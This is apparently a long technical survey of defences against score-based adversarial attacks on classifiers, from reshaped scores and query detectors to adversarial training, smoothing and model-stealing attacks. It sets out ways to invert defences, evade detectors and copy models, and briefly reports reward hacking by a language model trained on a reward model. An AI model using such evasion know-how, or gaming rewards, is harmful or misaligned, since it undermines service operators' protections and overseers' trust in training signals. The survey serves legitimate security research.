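Suppose a picture has a true margin of 5, which the linear version reports as 1. The attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 4, but the reported margin rises to 2, so they discard it. A change that raises the true margin to 5.5 lowers the reported margin, so they keep it. They can succeed only with a single change large enough to take the true margin below zero.

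Under the sine version, the reported margin at first falls along with the true margin. It reaches a low point when the true margin is about 4.3, and an ordinary attacker gets stuck there. If the true margin keeps falling, the reported margin rises until the true margin is about 1.7, then falls to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested the linear version of AAA on CIFAR-10, with the attacker limited to changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255. After 2,500 Square Attack queries per picture, the classifier was 80.6% accurate with AAA, 49.2% with input noise and 0.1% with no defence. A classifier trained on adversarial examples was 67.4% accurate. Accuracy with AAA had already fallen to 81.4% after 100 queries, so the remaining 2,400 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

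### Keeping the confidence accurate

AAA also tries to give honest users an accurate confidence. The service searches for logits that make the following sum as small as possible:

|margin − L′| + 5 · |confidence − p|.

Here the confidence is the highest probability, and p is a corrected confidence that the service computes by dividing all the original logits by a constant. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues measured a drop from 2.7% to 2.2% with the sine version on another classifier.

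The margin can be wrong while the confidence is right because the confidence doesn't fix how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With K classes, the logit margin can vary by up to ln(K − 1) at a given confidence, which is 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, 2.2 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and zero for two classes. A two-class spam filter therefore can't give a misleading margin without also giving an inaccurate confidence. If it reported a logit margin of 5 as 1, its reported confidence would fall from 99.3% to 73.1%.

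An attacker could try following the confidence instead of the margin. Chen and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples, using Square Attack guided by the probability of the true class. Under this attack, the classifier's accuracy was 82.6% with AAA and 71.2% without it, about the same as when the attack followed the margin. The confidence was evidently still misleading from one step to the next, even though it was accurate on average.

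### Reversing direction when the search stalls

Chen and colleagues knew that an attacker could look for higher reported margins. In a test with 100 queries per picture, this lowered accuracy under the linear version from 81.4% to 57.3%. Under the same attack, accuracy with the sine version was 76.4%. They argued that an attacker who can't see the defence would need many extra queries and much work to discover how it operates.

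Two groups found a more effective attack in 2026. Dashtbani and colleagues call theirs Pendulum, and Fu and colleagues use the same idea:

1. The attacker searches for lower reported margins, as usual.
2. After k failed attempts in a row, they start keeping pictures with higher reported margins.
3. After another k failures in a row, they switch back, and they continue in this way until the label changes or the queries run out.

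Suppose the attacker is stuck at a true margin of 4.3 under the sine version. If they switch to raising the reported margin, they can move to a true margin of 3 and then 1.7. When the reported margin stops rising, they can switch back to lowering it until it reaches zero.

The attacker can also move in the wrong direction. The reported margin rises on both sides of 4.3, so the attacker may move back towards 5 and have to try again later. This probably explains part of the attack's high query count.

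Dashtbani and colleagues added Pendulum to Square Attack and tested it against the sine version, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.05.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 45.8% | 115 |
| With Pendulum, k = 5 | 74.9% | 2,370 |
| With Pendulum, k = 10 | 81.4% | 2,946 |

More queries alone would not have achieved this. In a separate test, raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased ordinary Square Attack's success rate only from 44.0% to 46.2%.

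Pendulum doesn't require the attacker to know τ or the curve's shape, so discovering the defence is less of an obstacle than Chen and colleagues suggested. The added cost is modest for a single picture, since 2,946 queries would have cost about $7 at Clarifai's lowest 2018 price.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches where an attacker can find a reliable direction. Their Dashed Line Defense breaks the curve into short pieces. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin, and r the distance of the true margin above b. The service reports one of two values:

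- **High branch:** b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- **Low branch:** b + hτ − hr

When the true margin falls, the reported margin falls on the high branch and rises on the low branch. The defaults are τ = 6 and h = 0.3. The service divides each interval into 50 stripes of width 0.12 and alternates between the branches from one stripe to the next.

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | High | 3.90 |
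| 2.9 | High | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | Low | 0.96 |
| 2.7 | High | 3.69 |
| 2.6 | Low | 1.02 |

An attacker who lowers the true margin from 3.0 to 2.9 and then 2.8 sees the reported margin fall each time. Every smaller true margin in the interval has a higher reported margin, so the attacker stops at 2.8. If they instead try to raise the reported margin, they may reach 2.7, which is on the high branch, but further increases there usually mean that the true margin has risen.

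Reshaped scores can also mislead honest users. In a two-class detector, true margins of 2.9 and 2.8 correspond to confidences of 94.8% and 94.3%. Dashed Line Defense would report 97.9% and 72.3%. A company that blocks files above 80% would block the first file and accept the second, although their true confidences are almost equal. Fu and colleagues show that the reported margin differs from the true one by at most τ, but they don't measure the effect on calibration.

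They also prove a limit on the success of the standard attack, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a version that chooses the branch at random for each query, taking the high branch with probability p. If the true margin starts at τ or more and no step changes it by as much as s, the probability of success is at most

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋.

With τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the limit is about 0.05% for s = 0.5, because the attacker must land on the high branch 11 times in a row. The limit is 50% for s = 3 and 100% for s = 6, which is no protection. The theorem therefore guarantees little against attacks that make large changes, and Square Attack starts with large ones. In the tests below, the standard attack succeeded on about 28% of the pictures.

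### Four attack tactics compared

Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that WideResNet-50 had classified correctly, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 2,500 queries. The standard version keeps a new picture only if it lowers the reported margin. The reversing version changes direction after 23 failures. The exploring version also accepts a worse picture half the time, and the simulated annealing version accepts worse pictures often at first and less often later. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after each attack.

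| Defence | Standard | Reversing | Exploring | Annealing | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 58.1% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 46.4% | 55.5% | 52.8% | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 64.8% | 60.9% | 60.9% |

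Dashed Line Defense had the highest worst-case accuracy on all three classifiers tested. On MaxViT-T, its lowest accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 73.0% for the better input-noise defense and 56.3% for the sine version of AAA.

However, the worst-case accuracy with Dashed Line Defense, 60.9%, comes from a weak attack and may reflect the attack more than the defence. Annealing left even the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, less than three points lower. With the chosen settings, the attack initially accepts about 89% of pictures whose reported margin is 3 higher than the current picture's, so it wanders a great deal.

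Fu and colleagues describe the worst case as a Nash equilibrium, where the attacker and defender both choose their best strategy. That holds only if the attacker has no options beyond these four. All four use the reported margin as it is, and none involves trying to calculate the true one.

### Recovering the true margin

The published formulas suggest a more direct attack. The calculations in this part are derived from those formulas, and none of the papers tests them as attacks. The calculations assume that the attacker sees precise logits, or can calculate the logit margin from precise probabilities.

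An attacker can recover the true margin by applying AAA's linear formula to the reported margin. If the true margin is 5, the service reports 6 − 5 = 1, and the attacker calculates 6 − 1 = 5. In practice the result would only be approximate, because the search for an accurate confidence also shifts the reported margin.

For Dashed Line Defense, the two branches never produce the same value except at the bottom of an interval. With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the low branch in the first interval gives values up to 1.8 and the high branch gives values from 1.8 to 6. The attacker can tell the branch from the size of the reply and reverse the right formula:

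- A reply of 3.9 is on the high branch, so the true margin is (3.9 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3.
- A reply of 0.9 is on the low branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.9) / 0.3 = 3.

This takes one query per picture and doesn't require the attacker to know which stripes belong to which branch. Fu and colleagues say the defence works partly because the low branch never exceeds the high one, but this property also lets the attacker identify the branch.

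Keeping τ and h secret would not help much. For the same true margin, the two branches differ by exactly r, because (1 − h)r + hr = r. An attacker can therefore make a tiny change that moves the picture into the next stripe and subtract one reply from the other. In the earlier table, true margins of 2.9 and 2.8 gave replies of 3.83 and 0.96, which differ by 2.87, close to both true margins.

In the paper's appendix, Fu and colleagues discuss one way to defeat the random version. An attacker could repeat a query until two different replies appear, then follow the higher one. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when both branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three, since each query after the first has an even chance of giving the other reply. They made the fixed version the default to avoid this attack. They don't consider an attack that identifies the branch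 from a single reply, which would work against both versions.

The sine version of AAA is harder to reverse because several true margins share one reported value. For example, a reported value of 3 can correspond to a true margin of about 0.6, 3.0 or 5.4. Any continuous curve that misleads the attacker must have this ambiguity, because a continuous curve without it would always rise or always fall. The linear version and Dashed Line Defense avoid the ambiguity by jumping from one value to another, which makes them reversible.

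### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense use only the margin. The newest proposal, in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, also uses the model's gradient, which the defender can compute exactly.

In the earlier model with two inputs, the gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker should lower x₁ and raise x₂. A defender would like the returned scores to suggest a gradient of (−2, 1), which would send the attacker the opposite way. Formally, the service chooses the returned probabilities to minimise the inner product

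⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩,

where f is the true margin between the two highest probabilities and f̃ is the returned one. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is 5 if the returned gradient equals the true one in the example, and −5 if it points the opposite way. The service must keep the top label and may change the probabilities by at most 0.5 in total.

The service can't solve this problem exactly, because the returned gradient depends on how its own altered replies change from one picture to the next. The researchers therefore assume that the altered logits respond to each pixel in the same way as the original ones, since the two sets of probabilities are close. This assumption is questionable because two curves can have similar values and very different slopes, which is how AAA misleads attackers.

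On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and up to 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against Gradient Confusion Defense, 43.4% against the sine version of AAA, and 47.3% against Random Logit Scaling. On ImageNet with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, AAA did better than Gradient Confusion Defense, with attack success rates of 26.7% and 33.8% respectively.

The researchers attribute the protection to the angle between the true and returned gradients. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was 25° to 28° for their defence and soon settled at 8° to 10° for AAA. But an attacker who follows a direction 27° away from the true gradient still makes about 89% as much progress per small step as one who follows the true gradient. The angle therefore probably doesn't fully explain the protection, especially as AAA protected ViT-B/16 better.

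### The adaptive test and the price

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* also tests two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averages ten replies for each picture, and the other is Pendulum with k = 10.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
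| Gradient Confusion Defense | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

The last column understates the risk for Gradient Confusion Defense, because ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same model. With that figure, the defense's lead over Random Logit Scaling shrinks from about six points to 2.4. The averaging test is also uninformative for AAA and Gradient Confusion Defense, because they always return the same scores for the same picture.

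Neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion Defense, and there may be better ones. On ImageNet, the service changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities and then rescales all of them to add up to one. Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between the other 980 probabilities, so those ratios still give the true differences between their logits. An attacker could pick one of these classes and try to raise its logit relative to the rest. This attack is also a derivation, and its success rate is unknown. It would require precise values for very small probabilities.

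The protection makes scores less accurate for honest users. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Gradient Confusion Defense changed each picture's probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. For example, the service could report 0.66 instead of 0.95 for one class and add the other 0.29 to other classes. The average is above the stated limit of 0.5, possibly because the service rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. The defence also makes each reply about 15% slower, and the operator needs access to the model's parameters.

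### Does an upper bound prove that an attack is slow?

The theoretical case for Gradient Confusion Defense begins with a bound on the attacker's gradient. The analysis imagines a service that returns the true score with probability p and the misleading one otherwise. After T steps of a gradient-estimation attack, the average squared size of the true gradient is at most

C/(p√T) − ((1 − p)/p) · A,

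where C depends on the model and on p, and A is the average inner product of the true and misleading gradients, slightly smoothed. If the defence makes A negative, the bound rises. The researchers conclude that the attacker needs more steps.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper bound only limits how large the gradient can be. A higher bound only weakens the guarantee that the attack makes progress. If the bound rises from 0.1 to 10, the actual value may still be 0.05. As p approaches zero, the bound can become infinite, and then it gives no information about the attack. The real defence always returns the misleading scores, which corresponds to p = 0. Proving that an attack is slow would require a lower bound on the number of queries it needs.

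The gradient is also the wrong measure of success, because it can be small while the margin is still positive. The convergence proof for Square Attack has the same limitation.

A second theorem in the paper gives the kind of bound needed, a lower bound on the attacker's mistakes. For very small random steps, the probability that the attacker misjudges whether a step helps is the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°. An angle of 27° gives a 15% chance of error, so the attacker would still judge 85% of the steps correctly.

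For larger steps, the theorem subtracts a correction from the guaranteed error rate, and this correction grows with the step size and the number of input values. For an image with 150,528 values and random changes of about 0.05 to each, the correction is roughly 3,000 times a measure of how sharply the two margins curve compared with their slopes. At an angle of 27°, the theorem therefore guarantees some protection only if that measure is below about 0.00005.

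For Dashed Line Defense, Fu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected number of times a reversing attacker must change direction. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and steps that change the margin by less than 0.5, the bound is five. If each reversal follows 23 failed attempts, those attempts take about 115 queries in total, well within the budget of 2,500. The reversing attack did much worse in the experiments than this bound suggests, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

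## Which defences leave the scores truthful?

An operator can make attacks harder without adding noise to the scores or reshaping them, either by refusing suspicious queries or by using a model that is harder to fool. Detecting suspicious queries can stop long searches, but it works less well against attacks that need only a few queries, and it cannot detect work done on another model. Using a model that is harder to fool gives partial protection against all of these attacks, but on images it usually reduces the model's accuracy.

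### Why attack queries look alike

Most score-based attacks send slightly changed copies of one picture. If each colour value may change by at most 0.05, two copies can differ by at most 0.1 in any value, and most differ much less. Label-only attacks may start from another picture, but they also approach the original in small steps. Li, Shan and colleagues, who developed the detector Blacklight, found that the l2 distance between consecutive attack queries on ImageNet was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two random photographs.

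A service that keeps a record of earlier queries can look for such near-copies. Researchers call this a stateful defence, because the reply depends on those queries as well as the current input.

### A separate history for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an early detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. For every new query, the service finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its history. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would cause a false alarm.

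They then counted how many accounts an attacker would lose for each targeted adversarial example. In the last two rows, the attacker disguises each query by changing its brightness or by using a neural network trained for the purpose.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, label-only version | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
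| NES with changed brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES with a disguising network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

In the first three rows, the attacker loses one account every 51 queries. The detector can't react faster because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attack that takes thousands of queries would therefore need many accounts, but a Square Attack with the earlier average of 74 queries would need only two.

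An attacker with one account could instead wait for the service to delete old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections this way takes more than a year. A user sending 1,800 queries per minute, Google's limit at the time, would fill 5.5 GB in 100 hours, which would have cost the provider only about $0.14 a month to store.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed their detector for services that return only labels, and an appendix shows how an attacker can evade it when the service returns scores. The attacker calculates a picture's score without submitting the picture. Suppose they want the margin at (0.50, 0.50) in the earlier two-input model. They query two points further away, (0.70, 0.50) and (0.71, 0.50), and receive 0.70 and 0.72. The margin rises by 0.02 for each 0.01 increase in the first input, so at (0.50, 0.50) it must be 0.40 lower than at (0.70, 0.50),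 which gives the correct value of 0.30.

The result is approximate on a real classifier because the scores aren't exactly linear. The attacker picks a new random direction for each calculation, so each query has one close neighbour rather than 50. Chen, Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this lets score-based NES succeed against their detector.

### One history for all users

Blacklight needs only one close match to flag an attack, and it compares each query with those from every account, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker.

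1. The service rounds the colour values coarsely and writes them in one long row.
2. It takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, 3,053 runs in total, and applies a one-way hash function to each. This function turns a run into a number from which nobody can feasibly recover the run. A secret value in the calculation stops attackers from predicting the result.
3. It keeps the 50 highest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
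4. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query, the service rejects the new one.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so nearly all of the fingerprint usually stays the same. Two unrelated photographs share few runs.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four datasets, and it detected every attack before it succeeded. On ImageNet, it flagged between 94.9% and 99.9% of each attack's queries. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, attackers who kept opening new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against an older detector tested for comparison.

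A fingerprint takes at most 1,600 bytes, so a million need about 1.6 GB, and comparing a query with 100,000 earlier ones took a few milliseconds. The service deletes the fingerprints about once a day to save space, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and continue the next day. At roughly one accepted query per day, HopSkipJump, the fastest attack in this test, would have needed about three years, but a Square Attack of 74 queries would take about two and a half months.

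### Learning from the rejections

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers can use rejections to learn how different their queries must be to be accepted, and then keep them just different enough. This raised the attack success rate from almost zero to almost 100% on several datasets. The four defences they defeated included Blacklight and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner.

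A stricter threshold would catch more of these queries but also reject more legitimate ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such detectors. An operator therefore can't solve the problem just by adjusting the threshold.

Newer detectors analyse many queries together. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are too different. Linked queries form a group, and the group's suspicion score is the sum of the similarities along its links.

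Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries, and each after the first has a similarity of 0.4 to its closest predecessor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blacklight's threshold is 0.5, so it lets them all through. Query Provenance Analysis adds up the 39 similarities and gets 15.6. An honest user who sends two nearly identical holiday photographs, with a similarity of 0.9, triggers Blacklight but scores only 0.9 under Query Provenance Analysis.

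A statistical test then picks out groups with unusually high scores, and a small neural network examines the pattern of links. Attack queries tend to spread out around one picture, move on and spread out again. Without the network, the false alarm rate for honest users rose from zero to 5.3% in one set of tests.

### Honest users who send similar inputs

Some honest users also send long runs of similar inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues simulated this with frames from 100 YouTube videos of faces. The table also gives their results for ordinary traffic, in which 1% of queries came from attacks, and for the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues. PIHA is a detector that is similar to Blacklight but uses a different type of fingerprint.

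| Detector | Attack queries flagged | False alarms, ordinary traffic | False alarms, video frames | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 71% | 0.77% | 31.68% | 77.63% |
| PIHA | 77% | 0.17% | 23.66% | 87.72% |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 96% | 0.04% | 0.23% | 4.08% |

Blacklight's 0.77% false-positive rate comes mostly from one test on handwritten digits, where the rate was 13%. On photographs it was about 0.1%. The rate on video frames is a much more serious problem, because a service that refused almost a third of a customer's frames would be unusable for video.

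Other services have the same difficulty. A company may send one newsletter to thousands of people with only the name changed, and a student may submit several drafts of an essay. Rejecting a query harms these users less than banning their accounts, which is one reason Li, Shan and colleagues chose it. Exact duplicates are easier to handle, because the service can return the stored score without giving an attacker new information.

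When four attacks ran at once among ordinary queries, Query Provenance Analysis still found 97% of the attack queries if all four targeted the same picture and 94% if they targeted different ones. But it examines only groups of more than 15 queries, and it needed about 20 on average to detect an attack. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive version of Square Attack still succeeded 20% of the time, because it needed fewer than ten queries for some pictures.

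This weakness may be larger than the average of 4.08% suggests. Li, Zhang and colleagues used the l2 version of Square Attack, which took an average of 346 queries on ImageNet without a defence. The l-infinity version needed a median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 in the test described earlier, so more than half of those attacks would have ended before the detector examined the group. The adaptive attack could see the detector's decisions, but it was designed to beat thresholds on single pairs of queries. An attack designed to keep the groups small might do better.

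In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) subtract each query from the next and calculate the cosine of the angle between successive changes, instead of comparing the queries themselves. This works on NES, for example, which typically submits x + u, x − u, x + v and x − v, where u and v are random patterns. The first change is −2u and the second is u + v. Random patterns with many values have almost equal lengths and are almost at right angles to each other, so the cosine is close to −0.71, whatever the picture shows. For unrelated photographs, the cosine varies widely.

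A small neural network examines the distribution of the last 256 cosines. It detected at least 99.4% of attack sequences from six methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Park and colleagues report that it withstood two adaptive attacks much better than earlier detectors. The six methods did not include Square Attack, and an attack of 74 queries would supply less than a third of the 256 values. The operator also has to decide how to group queries into sequences. Grouping them by account helps an attacker who has many accounts, while putting the whole service's queries in one sequence mixes the attack with everyone else's queries.

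Similar methods exist for text. *Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* reports a detection rate above 99.9% for a detector that looks for suspiciously similar sequences of texts.

All of these detectors miss an attacker who develops the adversarial example on a surrogate model and submits only the result, so the model itself has to be robust to that attack.

### Adversarial training

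In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. The aim is to find parameters θ that minimise the average of

max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ within the perturbation budget.

Here y is the correct label, and the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each batch of pictures, the developer searches for the most harmful changes, usually with the model's gradient, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. If the search takes ten gradient steps, each adjustment needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The extra computation is a serious obstacle for large models, since even ordinary training can cost millions of dollars, as *AdvQDet* (2024) points out.

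In the CIFAR-10 test of AAA described earlier, adversarial training alone kept a classifier about two-thirds accurate under Square Attack.

Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a variant called ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples from several models. They then attacked the classifier with examples prepared on a model they had not used in training.

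| Classifier | Errors on ordinary pictures | Success of a one-step transfer attack | Success of a stronger transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% |

After the training, the classifier made barely more errors on the transfer attacks than on ordinary pictures. But its errors on ordinary pictures nearly doubled, rising by 68 per 1,000. The size of this increase depends on the model, the data and the perturbation budget, so these 2019 figures are an example and not a general rate.

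The same classifier remained vulnerable to search-based attacks. With up to 200,000 queries, the Boundary Attack reached its target on 95% of pictures, while the best version of NES succeeded on 17%. The classifier's training used only one-step attacks, so it did not include the more carefully optimised examples that a search can find. Fu and colleagues also warn that adversarial training often generalises poorly to attacks outside the training set.

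### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a stronger attack will fail, but randomized smoothing can prove that attacks within a limited distance of the original picture will fail. The service adds independent, normally distributed noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The random input noise discussed earlier uses only one copy per query and is meant to confuse the attacker. Smoothing averages out the noise, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model completely.

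Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an l2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so noise of 0.25 gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

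The proof bounds how far an attacker can lower the original label's probability by shifting the cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates that label from all others, and the attacker shifts the cloud straight towards the boundary. A shift of size r then lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.16 leaves at least 74% of the copies with the original label, and a shift of 0.32 leaves at least half.

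| Share of noisy copies with the label | Radius with noise 0.25 | Radius with noise 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |

More noise gives a larger radius only if the classifier still recognises the picture, so developers usually train it on noisy pictures. Even then, strong noise hides details and reduces accuracy.

A radius of 0.32 is small for a photograph. An attacker who spreads a change of that size equally over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 picture can move each value by only about 0.2 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The l2 attacks described earlier had a limit of 5, almost 16 times the radius. An attack that goes beyond the radius may still fail, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

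The guarantee for a score is narrower than the one for a label. Suppose a detector returns the share of noisy copies it classifies as malicious, and a company blocks everything above 80%. An input with a true share of 90% is guaranteed to stay above that threshold only for changes up to 0.11. The detector also has to estimate the share from a limited number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, it needs 66 copies to be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 0.9, so each query takes at least 66 times as much computation.

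### The choice of model

An operator can gain some protection by choosing a different model. In the Square Attack tests by Fu and colleagues described earlier, three ready-made ImageNet classifiers with no defence differed widely in how well they resisted the attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy after the attack | With input noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 53.3% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 53.8% |
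| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 73.0% |

MaxViT-T kept its lead when the service added noise, so the choice of model and the runtime defence can complement each other. But without the defence, MaxViT-T still failed on 85% of attacked pictures, which is far from safe. The test also can't show whether the architecture made the difference, because the three models may have been trained differently.

### Training models that score text

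For text, adversarial training can reduce accuracy much less. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three kinds of model that return scores. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers put those passages in a better order, and reward models grade a language model's answers during its training.

The researchers tried to raise the scores of irrelevant passages and poor answers with three kinds of edit: adding typos and moving words, changing words using the model's gradient, and substituting plausible replacements suggested by another language model. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good texts, and search queries into irrelevant passages.

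One defence penalises the model during training whenever a manipulation raises a score. If s is the score of the original text and s′ is the score of the altered text, the penalty is (s′ − s)² when s′ > s, and zero otherwise. For search queries inserted into irrelevant passages, the penalty applies when the altered passage outscores a relevant one. The combined method uses these penalties for typing errors, gradient-guided changes and inserted text. It also trains the model on small changes to its internal representation of words.

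| Attack | Reranker, before and after training | Reward model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved words | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided changes | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Plausible replacements | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

The figures are attack success rates. The protection barely changed average performance on ordinary tasks, which rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model.

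Training a model against one attack did not always protect it against others. Training on typing errors also helped against gradient-guided changes, but it raised the success rate of inserted sentences on the reranker from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training only on inserted text nearly eliminated that attack on the reranker but made gradient-guided changes slightly more successful. For the reward model, the same training helped against every attack in the table.

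The attack using plausible replacements is the most worrying for a score-only interface, because it needs only the scores and another language model. It still defeated the trained reward model 97% of the time, although the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. Each step tested up to 256 texts, so the attack needed up to about 21,000 scores instead of 12,000. A detector of similar queries would have many chances to notice the attack.

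Tamber and colleagues also tested whether the training reduces reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high grades without giving better answers, as in the failed run with "Solution" as an answer. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and a second copy with an adversarially trained reward model. A separate LLM judge preferred the second copy's answers in 46.3% of comparisons and the first copy's in 42.6%. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

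The second copy also stayed closer to the original model during training. Both results are consistent with less reward hacking, but neither shows how many answers exploited the reward model. The advantage is also small and was measured by an LLM judge, which may have its own weaknesses.

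## What can scores reveal about the model and its training data?

An attacker who sees exact scores can recover every parameter of a simple model within a few dozen queries. With a larger model, the attacker can train a copy on the scores and use it to plan further attacks without querying the original. Scores can also show whether a person's record was in the training data, mainly when the model has memorised that data. Rounding the scores does little to prevent most of these attacks, and a service that returns only labels still leaks some information.

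### Solving for the parameters

Logistic regression is a common model for two-class decisions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)).

Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the last step:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all. Here is the calculation for two inputs, first with exact probabilities and then with probabilities rounded to one decimal place.

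| Input | Exact probability | Log-odds | Rounded probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The first row gives a bias of 0, and the other two then give the weights. These are 1 and −2 with exact probabilities, and about 0.85 and −2.20 with rounded ones. The copy made from rounded probabilities is inaccurate but still useful, because it gives the same label as the original for about 94% of input pairs with both values between 0 and 1.

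More queries can remove the rounding error. The reply changes from 0.5 to 0.6 where the exact probability is 0.55, and from 0.6 to 0.7 where it is 0.65. An attacker who varies x₁ finds these changes at x₁ values of about 0.20 and 0.62. Between those points, x₁ and the log-odds both rise by 0.42, so the weight on x₁ is 1.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested the equation-solving attack on logistic models trained on public data. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same labels as its original on all tested inputs. On Google's service, such an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

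They also attacked online services from Amazon and BigML, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying an Amazon-hosted model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

A decision tree needs a different attack because its score doesn't vary smoothly with the input. The tree applies a series of tests to the input, and each end point has its own label and confidence. Suppose a tree for loan applications returns 0.83 for an applicant aged 30 and 0.91 for an otherwise identical applicant aged 50. The tree must split on age somewhere between 30 and 50, and the attacker can find the dividing age by bisection. Tramèr and colleagues copied a BigML tree with 26 end points exactly, using 1,150 queries.

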